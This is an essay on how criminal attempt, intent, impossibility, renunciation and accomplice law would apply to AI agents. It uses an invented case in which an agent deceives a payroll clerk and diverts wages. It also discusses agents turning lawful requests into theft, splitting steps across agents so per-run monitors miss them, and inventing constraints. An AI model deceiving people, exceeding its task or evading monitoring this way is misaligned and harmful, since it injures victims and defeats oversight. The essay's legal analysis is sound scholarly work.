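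Whether an intention guides an act depends on where the act was leading. Suppose a man announces that he intends to climb a staircase, then puts his foot on the first stair. His intention caused both acts, but only the step would lead to the top if nothing got in his way and he did not change his mind. Yaffe concludes that the various conduct tests are meant to pick out acts that give good enough evidence of guidance. He thinks even Holmes's "proximity" makes sense only as a claim about what would have happened without obstacles or a change of mind. He admits that this leaves the line between preparation and attempt imprecise, and doubts that anyone can draw it much more precisely.

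If he is right, the line between preparation and attempt could move as the evidence improves. Someone whose intention is plain from reliable records could be guilty of an attempt at an earlier stage than someone whose purpose is obscure. A judge who thinks the tests exist to measure danger, or to give people a chance to repent, would not accept this. The disagreement matters in practice for AI agents, which may leave thousands of words of planning behind.

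### Eight steps toward a payroll

Take an invented case. A man tells an agent to divert a building firm's monthly payroll to an account that he controls, and then goes out to lunch. The log contains these steps:

1. 12:01: The agent writes a plan.
2. 12:02: It looks up the firm's payroll staff on public web pages.
3. 12:06: It opens an account under a false name to receive the money.
4. 12:11: It drafts a deceptive message to a payroll clerk.
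5. 12:12: It sends the message.
6. 12:31: It logs in to the payroll system with access that the clerk has given it.
7. 12:33: It changes the payee.
8. 17:00: The firm's system makes the payment.

The man wants to steal the money, and step 8 completes the theft. The table treats the agent's steps as his own and gives the earliest step that would probably count as attempted theft under each test. These are estimates, and for most of them a good lawyer could argue for one step earlier or later.

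| Test | First step likely to count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical proximity (strict version) | 7: changing the payee | Only the firm's own payment remains |
| Dangerous proximity | 6: logging in | The money is now within reach, as it never was in *Rizzo* |
| Indispensable element | 6: logging in | The agent cannot divert anything without access to the system |
| Probable desistance | 5: sending the message | Someone who has lied to the clerk will probably go on |
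| Unequivocality | 7: changing the payee | The earlier acts look ordinary if one ignores the words |
| Substantial step | 3: opening the account | An account in a false name has no lawful purpose here |
| More than merely preparatory | 6: logging in | Until then the agent is getting ready, as in *Geddes* |

A prosecutor could argue for step 2 under the Model Penal Code, since searching for the victim and scouting the scene are both on its list. But reading a firm's staff page is so common that it hardly confirms a purpose to steal. A cautious English judge might insist on step 7, because the court in *Gullefer* found no attempt where a man had also acted dishonestly but had not yet claimed the money.

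The earliest and latest lines are four steps apart because the tests measure different things. Strict proximity depends on what remains before the theft, and after step 7 nothing remains for the agent to do. The substantial step test depends on what the conduct shows about the man's purpose, and a false account shows a lot about it. The unequivocality test also concerns purpose, but its line falls late because it excludes most of the evidence. If a court counted the wording of the message as conduct, this line would move from step 7 to step 5.

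The choice of offence can matter as much as the choice of test, because a prosecutor with this log may never need to prove attempted theft. In England, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false statement in order to gain, whether or not anyone pays, so step 5 may already be a completed crime. American wire fraud does not require success either. Logging in may also be a hacking offence. The Congressional Research Service compares hacking laws to those against possessing burglars' tools, which punish a stage on the way to a worse crime. Where the law also punishes attempts at these earlier offences, drafting the message at step 4 might count as attempted fraud.

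### What changes when an agent takes the steps

How soon the crime would happen helps a court much less with AI agents than with humans. In 2023 the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states reviewed four cases in which it had found a substantial step. The defendants had all finished planning and meant to act soon, and in three of the cases the crime was a day or less away. By that measure, every step in the payroll log would be soon enough, including the plan. It is more useful to count what still has to go right. At 12:12 the theft is less than five hours away, but it depends on a clerk believing a lie, much as the sale in *Warren* depended on cocaine and money that nobody had yet brought.

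The agent's speed also removes the pauses in which a human offender might reconsider. Someone doing the same work by hand might research the staff one evening and write to the clerk a week later. The man at lunch makes one decision, and before he returns the agent has moved from preparation to attempt under every test in the table.

His agent also leaves a written plan, which human thieves seldom provide. If he read and approved it, the plan is excellent evidence of what he wanted. But the jury instructions in Mandujano's case and in Disanto's both treated planning as mere preparation, and a plan is not conduct, however clear it is. Courts may disagree about how far a plan can affect the interpretation of the steps that follow it. Among the decisions that the Congressional Research Service collects, one requires objective acts that mark the conduct as criminal, because of the danger of convicting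 people for their thoughts. Another allows a reasonable observer to view a step in its context. Opening an account looks far worse alongside the plan, so the second approach would favour the prosecutor at step 3. That would be proper on Yaffe's account, but it would defeat the purpose of the unequivocality test.

The probable desistance test fits agents worst because it assumes someone who hesitates. A person about to lie to a clerk may feel fear or shame, and courts have some sense of when those feelings stop holding people back. They have no comparable common knowledge about when an agent stops. It may refuse at step 4 or carry on through all eight steps, and a small change in wording may make the difference. An engineer could restart the agent from step 5 a hundred times and count how often it went on to change the payee. That would be a better measurement than any court has of a human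 defendant, but the legal question is whether the man, who was not watching the agent, would have given up.

Steps can also be spread across several agents, as they were in the breach of Hugging Face. One agent might open the account, another write to the clerk and a third change the payee. A monitor that reads each run separately may find nothing worse than a new account, an odd email and a routine edit. If one person directs all three agents, a court can treat their steps as that person's single course of conduct. *Acosta* supports this, because the majority considered the evidence as a whole. The police had never seen any cocaine, only a man carrying a heavy bag in and out of a building, and the other evidence was phone conversations about "tickets". If the agents are instead directed by three people who don't know of each other, quite possibly nobody has gone beyond preparation.

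### Could the instruction itself be the attempt?

One could argue that the man at lunch attempted the theft before step 1, because once he had typed the instruction he had nothing more to do. The strictest of the old tests, which counts only the last step within a person's power, would then place the attempt earliest. The Model Penal Code has a similar provision for crimes that include causing a result. A person attempts such a crime by doing anything that he believes will cause the result "without further conduct on his part".

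The provision covers only crimes that the law defines by a result, but theft usually consists of taking or obtaining something. Yaffe illustrates the difference with a woman who calls her dog across the road, where a car hits it. She has caused the dog to be crushed, but she has not crushed it. He argues that asking another person to bring something about can be an attempt if the crime consists of causing a result, but not if it consists of doing an act. On this view, instructing software to cause damage would be easier to treat as an attempt than instructing it to take money.

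Courts that refuse to treat hiring a killer as attempted murder usually reason that the killer still has to decide to act. In the payroll case no second person has to decide anything, so the man looks more like someone who sets a timer, although a timer, unlike an agent, can't choose its own steps or decline the job. A court might also compare the agent to the innocent agent in the Code's list of examples, though that example was written for people. Treating a typed sentence as a serious crime comes close to punishing a thought, and the man might say that he was joking or wanted to see whether the agent would refuse. A prosecutor would have a stronger case after waiting for the agent to do something outside the conversation, such as opening the account.

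### When the crime was impossible

Agents often work on simulated targets, and it may not be clear from a log which targets were real. Suppose the payroll system was a decoy that a security company had set up to catch thieves. The theft could not have succeeded, because there was no payroll to steal.

That would probably not help the man. Courts have traditionally distinguished factual impossibility, where some unknown fact prevents the crime, from legal impossibility, where the conduct would not be a crime even if everything went to plan. Pulling the trigger of an unloaded gun that one believes is loaded is a case of factual impossibility, and it is no defence to attempted murder. Buying rat poison at eighteen, while wrongly believing that the legal age is twenty-one, is a case of legal impossibility, and it is not a criminal attempt because the crime the buyer has in mind does not exist.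 For the same reason, a step does not become illegal because an agent wrote that it was.

The difficult cases fall between these. A hunter who shoots a stuffed deer out of season has made a factual mistake, but the mistake affects whether the law protects the target at all. The Model Penal Code avoids the problem by judging the defendant on the facts as he believed them to be. Michigan reached much the same result by interpreting its own statute. In *People v. Thousand* (2001), the state's Supreme Court allowed an attempt charge to proceed against a man who had sent an obscene picture to a deputy sheriff posing as a fourteen-year-old girl. In England, the House of Lords allowed a defence of this kind in 1985 but overruled itself within about a year in *R v Shivpuri* (1986), where a man who thought he was dealing in illegal drugs had only a harmless substance.

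Federal law is less clear. The Congressional Research Service reports that federal courts reject factual impossibility as a defence but sometimes concede that legal impossibility might still be one, though they usually then classify the case before them as factual. For some offences, including the theft of trade secrets, they have concluded that Congress ruled out the defence altogether. A man who sent an AI agent to steal decoy trade secrets would therefore be unlikely to succeed with an impossibility defence in federal court. If the police had planted the decoys, he might plead entrapment, but he would need evidence that they had pressured him into the crime rather than merely given him an opportunity to commit it.

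The opposite mistake is to take a real target for a simulated one. Suppose a tester tells an agent to rob a practice payroll, and a wrong setting connects the agent to a real firm. Impossibility is not at issue, since the theft may well succeed. The tester's defence is that he never intended to take anyone's money. Judging him on the facts as he believed them here works in his favour, because on those facts he was running an authorised exercise. The agent's log does not settle the question, because the agent may record a practice system as real or a real one as practice, and the tester's liability for attempt depends on his own belief.

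Testers may also be unsure whether a system is real, or may not care. Yaffe proposes that when a circumstance required for the crime is missing, a defendant can still be guilty of attempt if he believed or intended that it was present, but not if he was merely reckless about it. On this view, someone who sends an agent against a payroll system he thinks might be real would not be guilty of attempt if it turned out to be a decoy, but could be if it was real. His liability would depend partly on luck, but the proposal at least keeps a careless test of a fake system from counting as attempted theft.

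### When the agent stops, or someone stops it

If the run ends after step 6, with the agent logged in and the payee unchanged, the reason for stopping makes no difference to guilt in federal court. Someone who gives up during preparation has not committed an attempt, but giving up after a substantial step does not undo the attempt. A federal appeals court held this in *United States v. Young* (2010), and noted that every other federal appeals court to face the question had either agreed or suggested it would. A defendant who stopped short may get a somewhat lighter sentence, which the federal sentencing guidelines generally recommend for people who had not yet done everything the crime required.

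The Model Penal Code, by contrast, allows a full defence of renunciation, and some states have adopted that defence. The defendant must have abandoned the effort or prevented the crime, and his change of mind must be voluntary and complete. It is not voluntary if he stopped because new circumstances made him more likely to be caught or made the crime harder. It is not complete if he is only waiting for a better moment. The defence is meant to give a person partway through a crime a reason to stop.

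Yaffe would abolish the full defence. In his view, a person who has tried has already done what the law forbids, and a change of mind can at most justify a lighter sentence. The practical argument for the defence is stronger in the payroll case than in most, because the man can prevent the theft by typing one word at any time before the payment at 17:00, and the defence might persuade him to do so.

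If the agent stops by itself at step 6 and writes that the task looks like theft, the man has not renounced the crime, because he is still at lunch, expecting the money. For his liability, the agent's refusal is like a safe that will not open, and it gives him no defence under either body of law. The same is true if the operator's monitoring system shuts the run down, or if the clerk becomes suspicious and cuts off access.

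If the man orders the agent to stop, his reason and timing both matter. If he does so at 12:05, before the false account exists, he would probably not be guilty of an attempt under any of the tests. If he does so at 12:32 because he has had a change of heart, he could have a defence in a state that follows the Model Penal Code, but not in federal court. He would lose that defence if he gave the order because the firm had just announced a security check. He would also have to make sure that the agent stopped. New York's version of the defence requires further steps to prevent the crime where giving up is not enough, and closing the laptop may not stop an agent that runs on someone else's servers.

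He would also lose the renunciation defense if he told the agent to leave the building firm alone and try a roofing company instead. Under the Code, a person who moves on to a similar victim has not renounced his purpose. Acosta's defense failed for a related reason. He had rejected one delivery of cocaine, but by the next day he was discussing with an associate how to get more.

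## Finding the intent that an attempt requires

In the payroll case, the man at lunch intended to steal the money, so it was enough to ask how far his agent had gone. If nobody intends the crime, there is usually no attempt, even if the agent's log is identical.

### Why recklessness is not enough

In *R v Mohan* (1976), an English driver accelerated toward a police officer who had signalled him to stop. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to cause bodily harm by wanton driving. A person could commit the completed offence without meaning to hurt anyone, and the trial judge told the jury that the same was true of the attempt. The Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed that conviction. Under the court's definition, which Ashton quotes in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), an attempt requires a decision to bring about the offence so far as that lies within the defendant's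 power, whether or not he desires the result.

Murder works the same way. In England, a person who means only to cause serious injury is guilty of murder if the victim dies, but not of attempted murder if the victim survives, because attempted murder requires an intent to kill.

An attempt requires intent partly because of what it means to try. A driver who speeds past a school is risking children's lives, but he is not trying to hit a child. Purpose also matters more when no harm has occurred yet. A death is serious whatever the defendant intended, but an attempt may consist of ordinary acts, such as opening a bank account, that are criminal only because of their purpose. Without the intent requirement, the offence would also be very broad, since anyone who drove home drunk and hit nobody might be guilty of attempted manslaughter.

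Even if this driver is as blameworthy as one who kills, and was merely luckier, that doesn't show he was attempting a killing. It is a decent argument for punishing him, which legislatures usually do through a separate offence such as drunk driving.

The law sometimes accepts less than purpose for an attempt. Colorado's Supreme Court accepted a charge of attempted reckless manslaughter in *People v. Thomas* (1986). For crimes defined by a result, the Model Penal Code accepts a belief that the result will follow in place of a purpose to cause it. Someone who puts a bomb on an airliner to collect the insurance, certain that it will kill the passengers, has therefore attempted to murder them, even if he would be glad to see them survive. Courts may also accept less than purpose for the surrounding circumstances of a crime. In *R v Khan* (1990), the English Court of Appeal held that attempted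 rape requires an intent to have intercourse, but that recklessness about the other person's consent is enough.

### The same log with a different user

When the man orders the theft, he has the necessary purpose even though the agent chose every step. He would have it even if he thought the agent would probably refuse. Ashton gives the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss. If a low chance of success disproved intent, people could attempt murder without risk of conviction whenever they thought they would probably fail.

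Attaching a condition to the order would probably not help him either. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), a carjacker argued that he had not intended to kill anyone, because he would have used violence only if the drivers refused to hand over their keys. The Supreme Court held that this conditional intent was enough, although other courts have sometimes ruled the other way for other crimes. A man who tells an agent to steal only if honest methods fail is in much the same position.

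A person who commits a crime as a means to a good end cannot use that motive as a defence. In a 1960 English case, a man named Smith tried to expose corruption by offering a mayor a bribe, and the court held that he still intended to corrupt a public official. Someone who sends an agent into a real payroll system without permission also intends the break-in, even if the aim is to prove that the system's security is weak.

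Now suppose that the man owns the building firm and asks the agent only to lower its payroll costs. An outside company pays his workers. The agent deceives a clerk there, logs in, and changes the records so that part of the workers' wages will go back to the firm. If the clerk notices before the payment goes out, the owner has not attempted theft, because he wanted lower costs but did not intend to get them by stealing.

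His position changes if he learns of the plan in time. If he reads at 12:40 that the agent has altered the records and then clicks a button to continue, he has adopted the theft as his own means. If he reads it and does nothing, the answer is less clear, because the English statute applies to a person who "does an act", and letting a payment run is hard to describe as an act. A request for approval can therefore matter legally as well as for safety, because it may give an innocent user a criminal purpose.

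### When the user avoids finding out

In a third version, the owner thinks the agent is probably taking his workers' wages, because his costs fell last month by more than he could explain and several workers complained about missing overtime. The software offers him a daily summary of every change to the payroll records, and he switches the summary off.

This looks like wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer had bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. The fryer had no American patent markings because SEB had made it for sale abroad. The manufacturer then hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents but did not tell him that the design was a copy, and he failed to find SEB's patent. SEB later sued the manufacturer for inducing an American company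 to infringe the patent, a claim that required the manufacturer to have known that selling the fryers would be infringement.

The Court held that wilful blindness could replace that knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A person who merely knows of a substantial risk is reckless, which is not enough. Although this was a civil case, the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and federal courts apply the same test in criminal trials.

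The owner probably meets both conditions. He believes theft is likely, and he switched off the summary to avoid confirming it. An owner who had never opened the summary would be much harder to convict, because many people leave software running without reading its reports.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would go further, arguing that a court may infer the necessary knowledge when a company declines to run available tests of how an opaque system behaves under stress. This stretches the doctrine. The copying of the fryer was a particular fact that the manufacturer could have mentioned in one sentence, but a company that skips a test may have no particular crime in mind. Its failure looks more like negligence, or recklessness if it knew of the danger.

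Even in a clear case, wilful blindness establishes only knowledge, not purpose. It treats a person who suspected a fact as having known it, but a person can know that something will happen without aiming at it. A prosecutor might reply that the owner knew theft was lowering his costs, so theft was his means, as bribery was Smith's. But Smith knew exactly what he was offering, whereas the owner's knowledge is partly a legal fiction, and a court would have to infer a real aim from it. The better argument is that switching off the summary is evidence that the owner had already accepted the theft, and a jury could infer purpose from that in the ordinary way.

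The exceptions do not help much either. English juries may find intent where a defendant knew that a result was virtually certain, but believing it highly probable is not enough. The Model Penal Code's exception requires a belief that the result will happen, and it probably does not cover theft.

Wilful blindness is more useful to a prosecutor when the missing knowledge concerns a circumstance. Suppose the man tells an agent to transfer the balance of an old account to him, and deliberately avoids learning whose account it is. He aims to take the money and is unsure only about who owns it. A court can use wilful blindness to treat him as knowing that it belongs to someone else.

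### Could the agent itself have the intent?

When no person has the purpose, one response is to look for it in the software. Ashton, a researcher at University College London, tried to write definitions of intent that an algorithm could satisfy. He took them from legal sources rather than from psychology, partly so that a programmer who relied on them would be less likely to be surprised in court. On his account, an agent directly intends a result through an action if:

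- it could have chosen a different action
- it is able to observe or infer the result
- by its own estimate, the action could cause the result
- it aims at the result, or another available action was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause it

He adds three further kinds of intent. The examples below apply them to the original payroll theft.

| Kind of intent | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
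| Means-end | The result is a necessary step toward something else the agent intends | Gaining access to the payroll system |
| Oblique | The agent estimates that a side effect is almost certain, either from its action or if its aim succeeds | Leaving the workers unpaid |
| Ulterior | The agent is already committed to acting later if certain circumstances arise, and would then intend the result | Trying a second clerk if the first does not reply |

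An agent can obliquely intend a harm that is unlikely when it acts, provided the harm is almost certain if the agent's aim succeeds. Suppose the agent estimates a 20% chance that the clerk will believe its message. The workers will then probably be paid as usual, but they will almost certainly go unpaid if the theft succeeds, which is enough for oblique intent. Ashton reaches the same result for an insurance bomber whose bomb might not go off.

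An agent that met these definitions would still not be guilty of anything. Ashton thinks that showing it met them could serve as evidence about the owner, who would find it harder to claim he didn't know what his agent was set to do. Developers could also use the definitions to stop agents from planning crimes.

The second half of the last condition in the list is the definition's weak point. Driving to work makes a fatal crash slightly more likely than staying at home does, and every driver knows it. Under a literal reading of the definition, every commuter therefore intends a crash. Ashton anticipates the objection that this is too strict, and replies that courts reason this way when a man fires a loaded gun at someone's head. But firing the gun is very likely to kill and there is little other reason to do it, neither of which is true of commuting. Ashton acknowledges that a self-driving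 car built to avoid every bad outcome might never leave the garage, but his definition includes no threshold of risk below which a bad outcome counts as unintended.

Finding out what the agent estimated is also a problem. A language model may write down no estimate, or one that has little to do with its next step. Ashton wrote in 2021 that an algorithm's predictions would presumably be observable, but that is true only of some programs. One way to test for intent without a reliable estimate is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. Ashton describes a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) on which, roughly, an outcome is intended if the agent would have chosen differently had that outcome been unobtainable. An engineer could rerun the cost-cutting agent in a copy of the payroll system where diverted wages no longer lowered the firm's costs. If the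 agent stopped writing to the clerk, it had probably sent the original message to divert the wages. However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach never counts side effects as intended, so under that approach the insurance bomber would not have intended the deaths.

Ashton suggests that, under his definition of ulterior intent, releasing an agent with fixed behaviour may already be an attempt under the English statute if the agent would commit a crime in some future situation. He compares this to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The worry seems overstated, because releasing an agent that would rob a payroll if it ever came across one is surely still preparation rather than an attempt.

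### The Random Darknet Shopper

Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2020) conclude that an AI system programmed to have beliefs, desires and intentions could have a sufficient guilty mind to commit a crime. As Ashton summarises their argument, an AI system can commit the guilty act, and it can also perceive its surroundings, interpret them and predict what will happen next. For the element of will, they rely on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between beliefs, desires and intentions. A person can have conflicting desires, such as wanting to be in Los Angeles and in Shenzhen tomorrow, but an intention is a commitment to one plan.

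The Random Darknet Shopper was an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to buy something at random from a darknet market, an online marketplace that hides its users' identities. The sellers posted the goods, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, to a Swiss gallery that exhibited them. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. According to *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019), the authorities later returned everything except the Ecstasy, and the prosecutor accepted that possessing it was a reasonable way to spark public debate. Ashton adds that the prosecutor was satisfied that nobody would sell or take the drugs.

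The program made a purchase that would have been a crime for a person, but it is unlikely to have had a guilty mind, because it chose at random and the pills' illegality played no part in its choice. The artists are more likely to have had one, since they sent a random buyer to a market where many of the goods were illegal and should not have been surprised by the result. But if the seller had cancelled the order, prosecutors would have had difficulty proving that the artists attempted to buy Ecstasy. At most, the artists had accepted a risk of buying drugs, unless a court decided that they intended to buy whatever the program chose, including drugs.

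More generally, few current agents have the structure that Lagioia and Sartor describe. Some older programs stored beliefs, desires and intentions separately, so an investigator could look up the plan a program was committed to. In an agent built on a language model, the nearest equivalent is a written plan, which the agent may abandon at the next step. A defender of their account could reasonably reply that people don't store their intentions in a labelled place either, and that courts infer them from behaviour. But the argument would then rest on how the program acts rather than how it is built.

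### Treating behaviour as evidence

Gervais and Nay start from behaviour. In their view, intent in law has never been a report on what is happening inside someone's head. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies. They propose five factors for deciding whether to treat what an AI system does as intentional:

- how much it chooses without human direction
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
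- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for example because it deals with children or with people's money

One experiment tested an agent's persistence by having it build a small web server despite deliberately introduced faults, such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command, and it succeeded more often when all four kinds of fault were present than when the faults were mild, apparently because it abandoned its original approach altogether. In another experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

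The exact results deserve some caution because the tasks were harmless and Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human steering. The pattern is still relevant to the owner who wanted lower payroll costs, because an agent that keeps its goal but freely changes its methods might turn a lawful request into a theft. This suggests that a user's instruction is weak evidence that he intended the agent's methods.

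Gervais and Nay would not use their factors to convict the agent, because punishment requires someone who can be blamed. They would attribute its conduct to the people and companies responsible for the agent, mostly in contract and tort. In criminal law, the agent's known persistence could help show that a company was aware of a risk. That awareness is evidence of recklessness, so it cannot establish the purpose that an attempt requires.

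The difficulty of explaining a system and the vulnerability of its users are odd signs of intent. A system doesn't become more purposeful because people can't explain it. Gervais and Nay reply that these factors justify treating conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and that the same system might meet the threshold in tort but not in criminal law. Their answer is fair for deciding who should pay for an accident, but it would be a poor one in a criminal trial, where the fact that nobody can explain what happened ought to help the defendant.

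Mukherjee and Chang also use the agent's behaviour as evidence about people, an approach they call "operational agency". They treat the goals built into a system as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care its makers took. If a developer rewarded a system in training for getting around copyright protection, Mukherjee and Chang would treat that as direct evidence of an intent to infringe. If the developer instead rewarded it for keeping users engaged regardless of the consequences, and it produced harmful material, they would see evidence of recklessness or negligence.

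This could help a prosecutor show purpose if the developer had designed an agent to steal and called it something else. It would not help against the owner who wanted lower payroll costs, or against the developer of a general-purpose model. The system's predictions don't show purpose there either, since a logged warning that nobody read is not evidence of what anyone wanted.

The framework is also in tension with itself, because Mukherjee and Chang describe a system's goals as the operational will of its creators, yet they developed the framework for systems that devise strategies their creators did not choose. If an agent arrived at theft by itself, its pursuit of theft is not evidence of anyone's will. They answer that the three kinds of evidence work together, so a goal that nobody built in may still point to poor foresight or weak safeguards. That can support a claim of carelessness,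 but not a charge of attempt, which requires intent.

### Punishing the agent

Abbott and Sarch consider whether a court should convict the software itself in "hard AI crimes", where a machine does what would be a crime for a person and nobody can identify a human who is criminally to blame. In their example, a shopping program buys necessities for student rooms. It learns that other sites are cheaper than Amazon and that people define necessities broadly, and eventually it orders Ecstasy in a way its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

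A conviction might still do some good. If a court ordered the program's destruction, its owner would lose a valuable asset, so owners and developers would have a reason to be careful. Official condemnation might also give victims some satisfaction, since people readily blame machines that seem human. Abbott and Sarch are wary of this second benefit, because a punishment can be popular without being just, and because condemning a machine as though it were a person might encourage the idea that it has rights.

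The obvious objection is that software has no guilty mind and cannot weigh reasons, so it is the wrong kind of thing to punish. They offer three replies:

- A court could attribute a human's state of mind to the software, as it attributes an employee's to a company.
- A legislature could create strict liability offences for AI systems.
- A court could find a guilty mind in the system's own behaviour. As Ashton describes this proposal, a system that gathers information, forms strategies and is aware of its legal duties might show disregard for them by breaking them anyway.

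For attempts, only the last of these replies has much chance of working. If no human intended the crime, there is no human intent to attribute to the software. Strict liability removes the need for a guilty mind, but nothing counts as an attempt without an intention to do something. A legislature could make the agent's earlier step an offence in itself, but that would be a different crime. The last reply depends on a theory of intent in software, which has the same difficulties as Ashton's definitions.

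Abbott and Sarch conclude that the case for punishing AI is coherent but that the punishment is not justified, because it would require radical legal changes and might harm innocent owners and users. Modest changes to the criminal law for people, together with wider civil liability, could bring most of the same benefits. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, whom they discuss, sees no reason to spare an AI system that meets every element of an offence, since courts already convict companies. But a company has employees whose intentions a court can examine and money to pay a fine. An agent may have neither, and its owner can replace it with another copy.

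### Does the law leave a gap?

If the intent must belong to a person, one can argue that the law has least to offer when it could do most good:

1. An attempt requires a person with the purpose of committing the crime. If an agent moves toward a theft that nobody wanted, nobody has attempted it.
2. If someone stops the agent in time, nobody has committed the completed crime.
3. If the harm never happened, there is usually no damage to sue for.
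4. The stage at which it is most useful to stop an agent is therefore the stage with the least liability.

The first premise holds in most cases. It fails where a user discovers the plan and approves it, and it may fail where a court accepts a mental state less than purpose, as Colorado's did. Neither exception applies to an owner who asked for lower costs and heard nothing more until the clerk called.

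The second premise looks weaker, because the agent's lie to the clerk might already be fraud and its login might already be hacking. But these offences usually require a guilty mind too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, generally applies to people who access a computer intentionally or knowingly. If no person intended the login, treating it as a completed crime still leaves the problem of finding intent. Offences based on recklessness or endangerment could cover some of these cases, though they punish creating a risk, not attempting a crime.

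The third premise depends on when the agent stops and who is suing. Nobody has lost anything if the agent stops after reading the payroll company's website, but if it stops after logging in, the company may have to replace passwords and pay investigators. In the Hugging Face breach, if OpenAI had shut down its agents on the evening of 10 July, Hugging Face would have had to replace exposed credentials, but its source code would not have been stolen. Modal's customer had already lost control of a rented computer the day before. Stopping an agent can therefore prevent harm to one victim even when it is too late to prevent harm to another.

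Such costs can still be hard to recover. Courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for financial loss that involves no injury or property damage. The CFAA lets victims sue for the cost of responding to a hack, generally if it comes to at least $5,000 within a year. But they must show that the defendant violated the Act, which again raises the question of intent.

The conclusion is broadly right about liability, but the law still gives operators a reason to stop early, because an operator that halts its own agent avoids paying for the harm that would have followed. Making the operator liable for the halted run could even discourage it from checking for problems or keeping a log of what it found.

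The strength of that incentive depends on how much the operator expects to pay. Suppose that one run in a hundred would cause a loss of £1 million, and that a victim has a 30% chance of tracing the loss to the operator and winning in court. The average harm is £10,000 a run, but the operator can expect to pay only £3,000. It would have a financial reason to buy a check that prevented the harm for £2,000 a run, but not one that did so for £5,000, even though the £5,000 check would also save more than it cost. The operator would expect to pay even less if it could not afford the full £1 million.

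It also matters who stopped the agent. The absence of liability rewards an operator whose own monitoring caught it. But the operator also pays nothing if a suspicious clerk happened to catch the agent, even though the operator did nothing to prevent the theft and may start the same agent again the next day.

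## Deciding who is an accomplice

Several people may be involved in a single run. In the payroll theft, a friend might have lent the man an account to receive the money, a stranger might have done a paid errand for the agent, and a company supplied the model. To decide whether any of them is an accomplice, a court first looks for a perpetrator, someone who committed or attempted the crime. It then asks what the alleged helper did, and after that what the helper knew and wanted. An AI agent makes it difficult to identify a perpetrator, because it can carry out every act a crime requires but cannot itself commit a crime.

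### Why there has to be a perpetrator

Under section 2 of title 18 of the United States Code, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal crime faces the same punishment as the person who commits it. England has had much the same rule since the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861. Lawyers call this complicity. It makes a person guilty of somebody else's crime rather than of a separate offence, so the friend who knowingly lends his account for the payroll theft is guilty of theft.

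Even very slight help can make someone an accomplice. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), where the English Court of Appeal accepted that a man who says "oh goody" on hearing that someone intends to kill his wife has given enough encouragement.

Most people whose actions help a crime avoid liability as accomplices because they lack the required mental state. Section 2.06 of the Model Penal Code requires a purpose to promote or facilitate the crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a man who joins a drug deal is not an accomplice to the use of a gun unless he learned of the gun while he could still walk away. English courts have accepted a lesser mental state than purpose. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), an employee of the Board saw that a lorry was overloaded but gave the driver the ticket he needed to leave. The court held the Board guilty of aiding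 the driver's offence, though the Board had nothing to gain from the extra weight.

A person can be an accomplice only if someone committed a crime. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), an English bus conductor signalled to his driver that it was safe to reverse, and the bus hit two pedestrians. Magistrates cleared the driver of careless driving because he had relied on the signals. The High Court then quashed the conductor's conviction for helping the driver to drive carelessly, because the driver had not committed that offence.

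Anyone who helps an AI agent may be in the conductor's position. The agent cannot commit a crime, so the helper has no crime to share in unless some person has committed one. Krook argues that the helper can still be guilty, because courts may convict an accomplice when the perpetrator goes free. But that rule applies when the perpetrator has died, fled, won immunity or been acquitted by another jury. Section 2.06 still requires proof that someone committed the offence.

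Accomplice liability also fails when the agent is the helper. If an agent advises a burglar, the burglar is as guilty as he would have been without the advice, but he has no accomplice.

### Treating the user as the perpetrator

One way around the problem is innocent agency, where a person who gets someone else to carry out a crime counts as the perpetrator if the other person has no guilty mind or is too young or too ill to be responsible. In a sixteenth-century English case that Krook retells, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their child, who died. She was innocent because she didn't know about the poison, but Saunders was guilty of murder even though he hadn't handed the child the apple himself.

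A mistaken belief can protect the intermediary too. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, knowing she did not consent. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction for rape because he had believed that she consented, but upheld Leak's.

If an agent takes the place of the wife or the friend, the user who ordered the crime becomes the perpetrator. The wording of the Model Penal Code does not quite fit, because it covers causing "an innocent or irresponsible person" to act. A prosecutor hardly needs it, though, because the agent can be treated as a tool, whose state of mind is irrelevant. A thief who uses a fishing rod to hook keys through a letterbox has taken them himself. American courts have treated software as a tool for decades. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early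 internet. It spread far faster than he had planned and he directed none of its individual moves, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction for unauthorised access in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

The second half of section 2 fits agents even better, because it sets no condition on who or what carries out the act. It applies to anyone who wilfully "causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if he or another person did it directly.

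A human intermediary who freely decides to commit a crime takes on the blame for it, which often breaks the link with the person who used him. A defence lawyer might argue that an agent also breaks this link because, unlike a fishing rod or Morris's program, it chooses its own steps. But an agent cannot take on blame, so a court that accepted the argument would let the user go free because his tool could choose its own steps.

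Whichever route the prosecutor takes, the user is guilty only of crimes for which he himself had a guilty mind. Saunders had asked a man named Archer how to kill his wife. The judges held that Archer was not an accomplice to the child's murder, because he had advised Saunders only on killing his wife.

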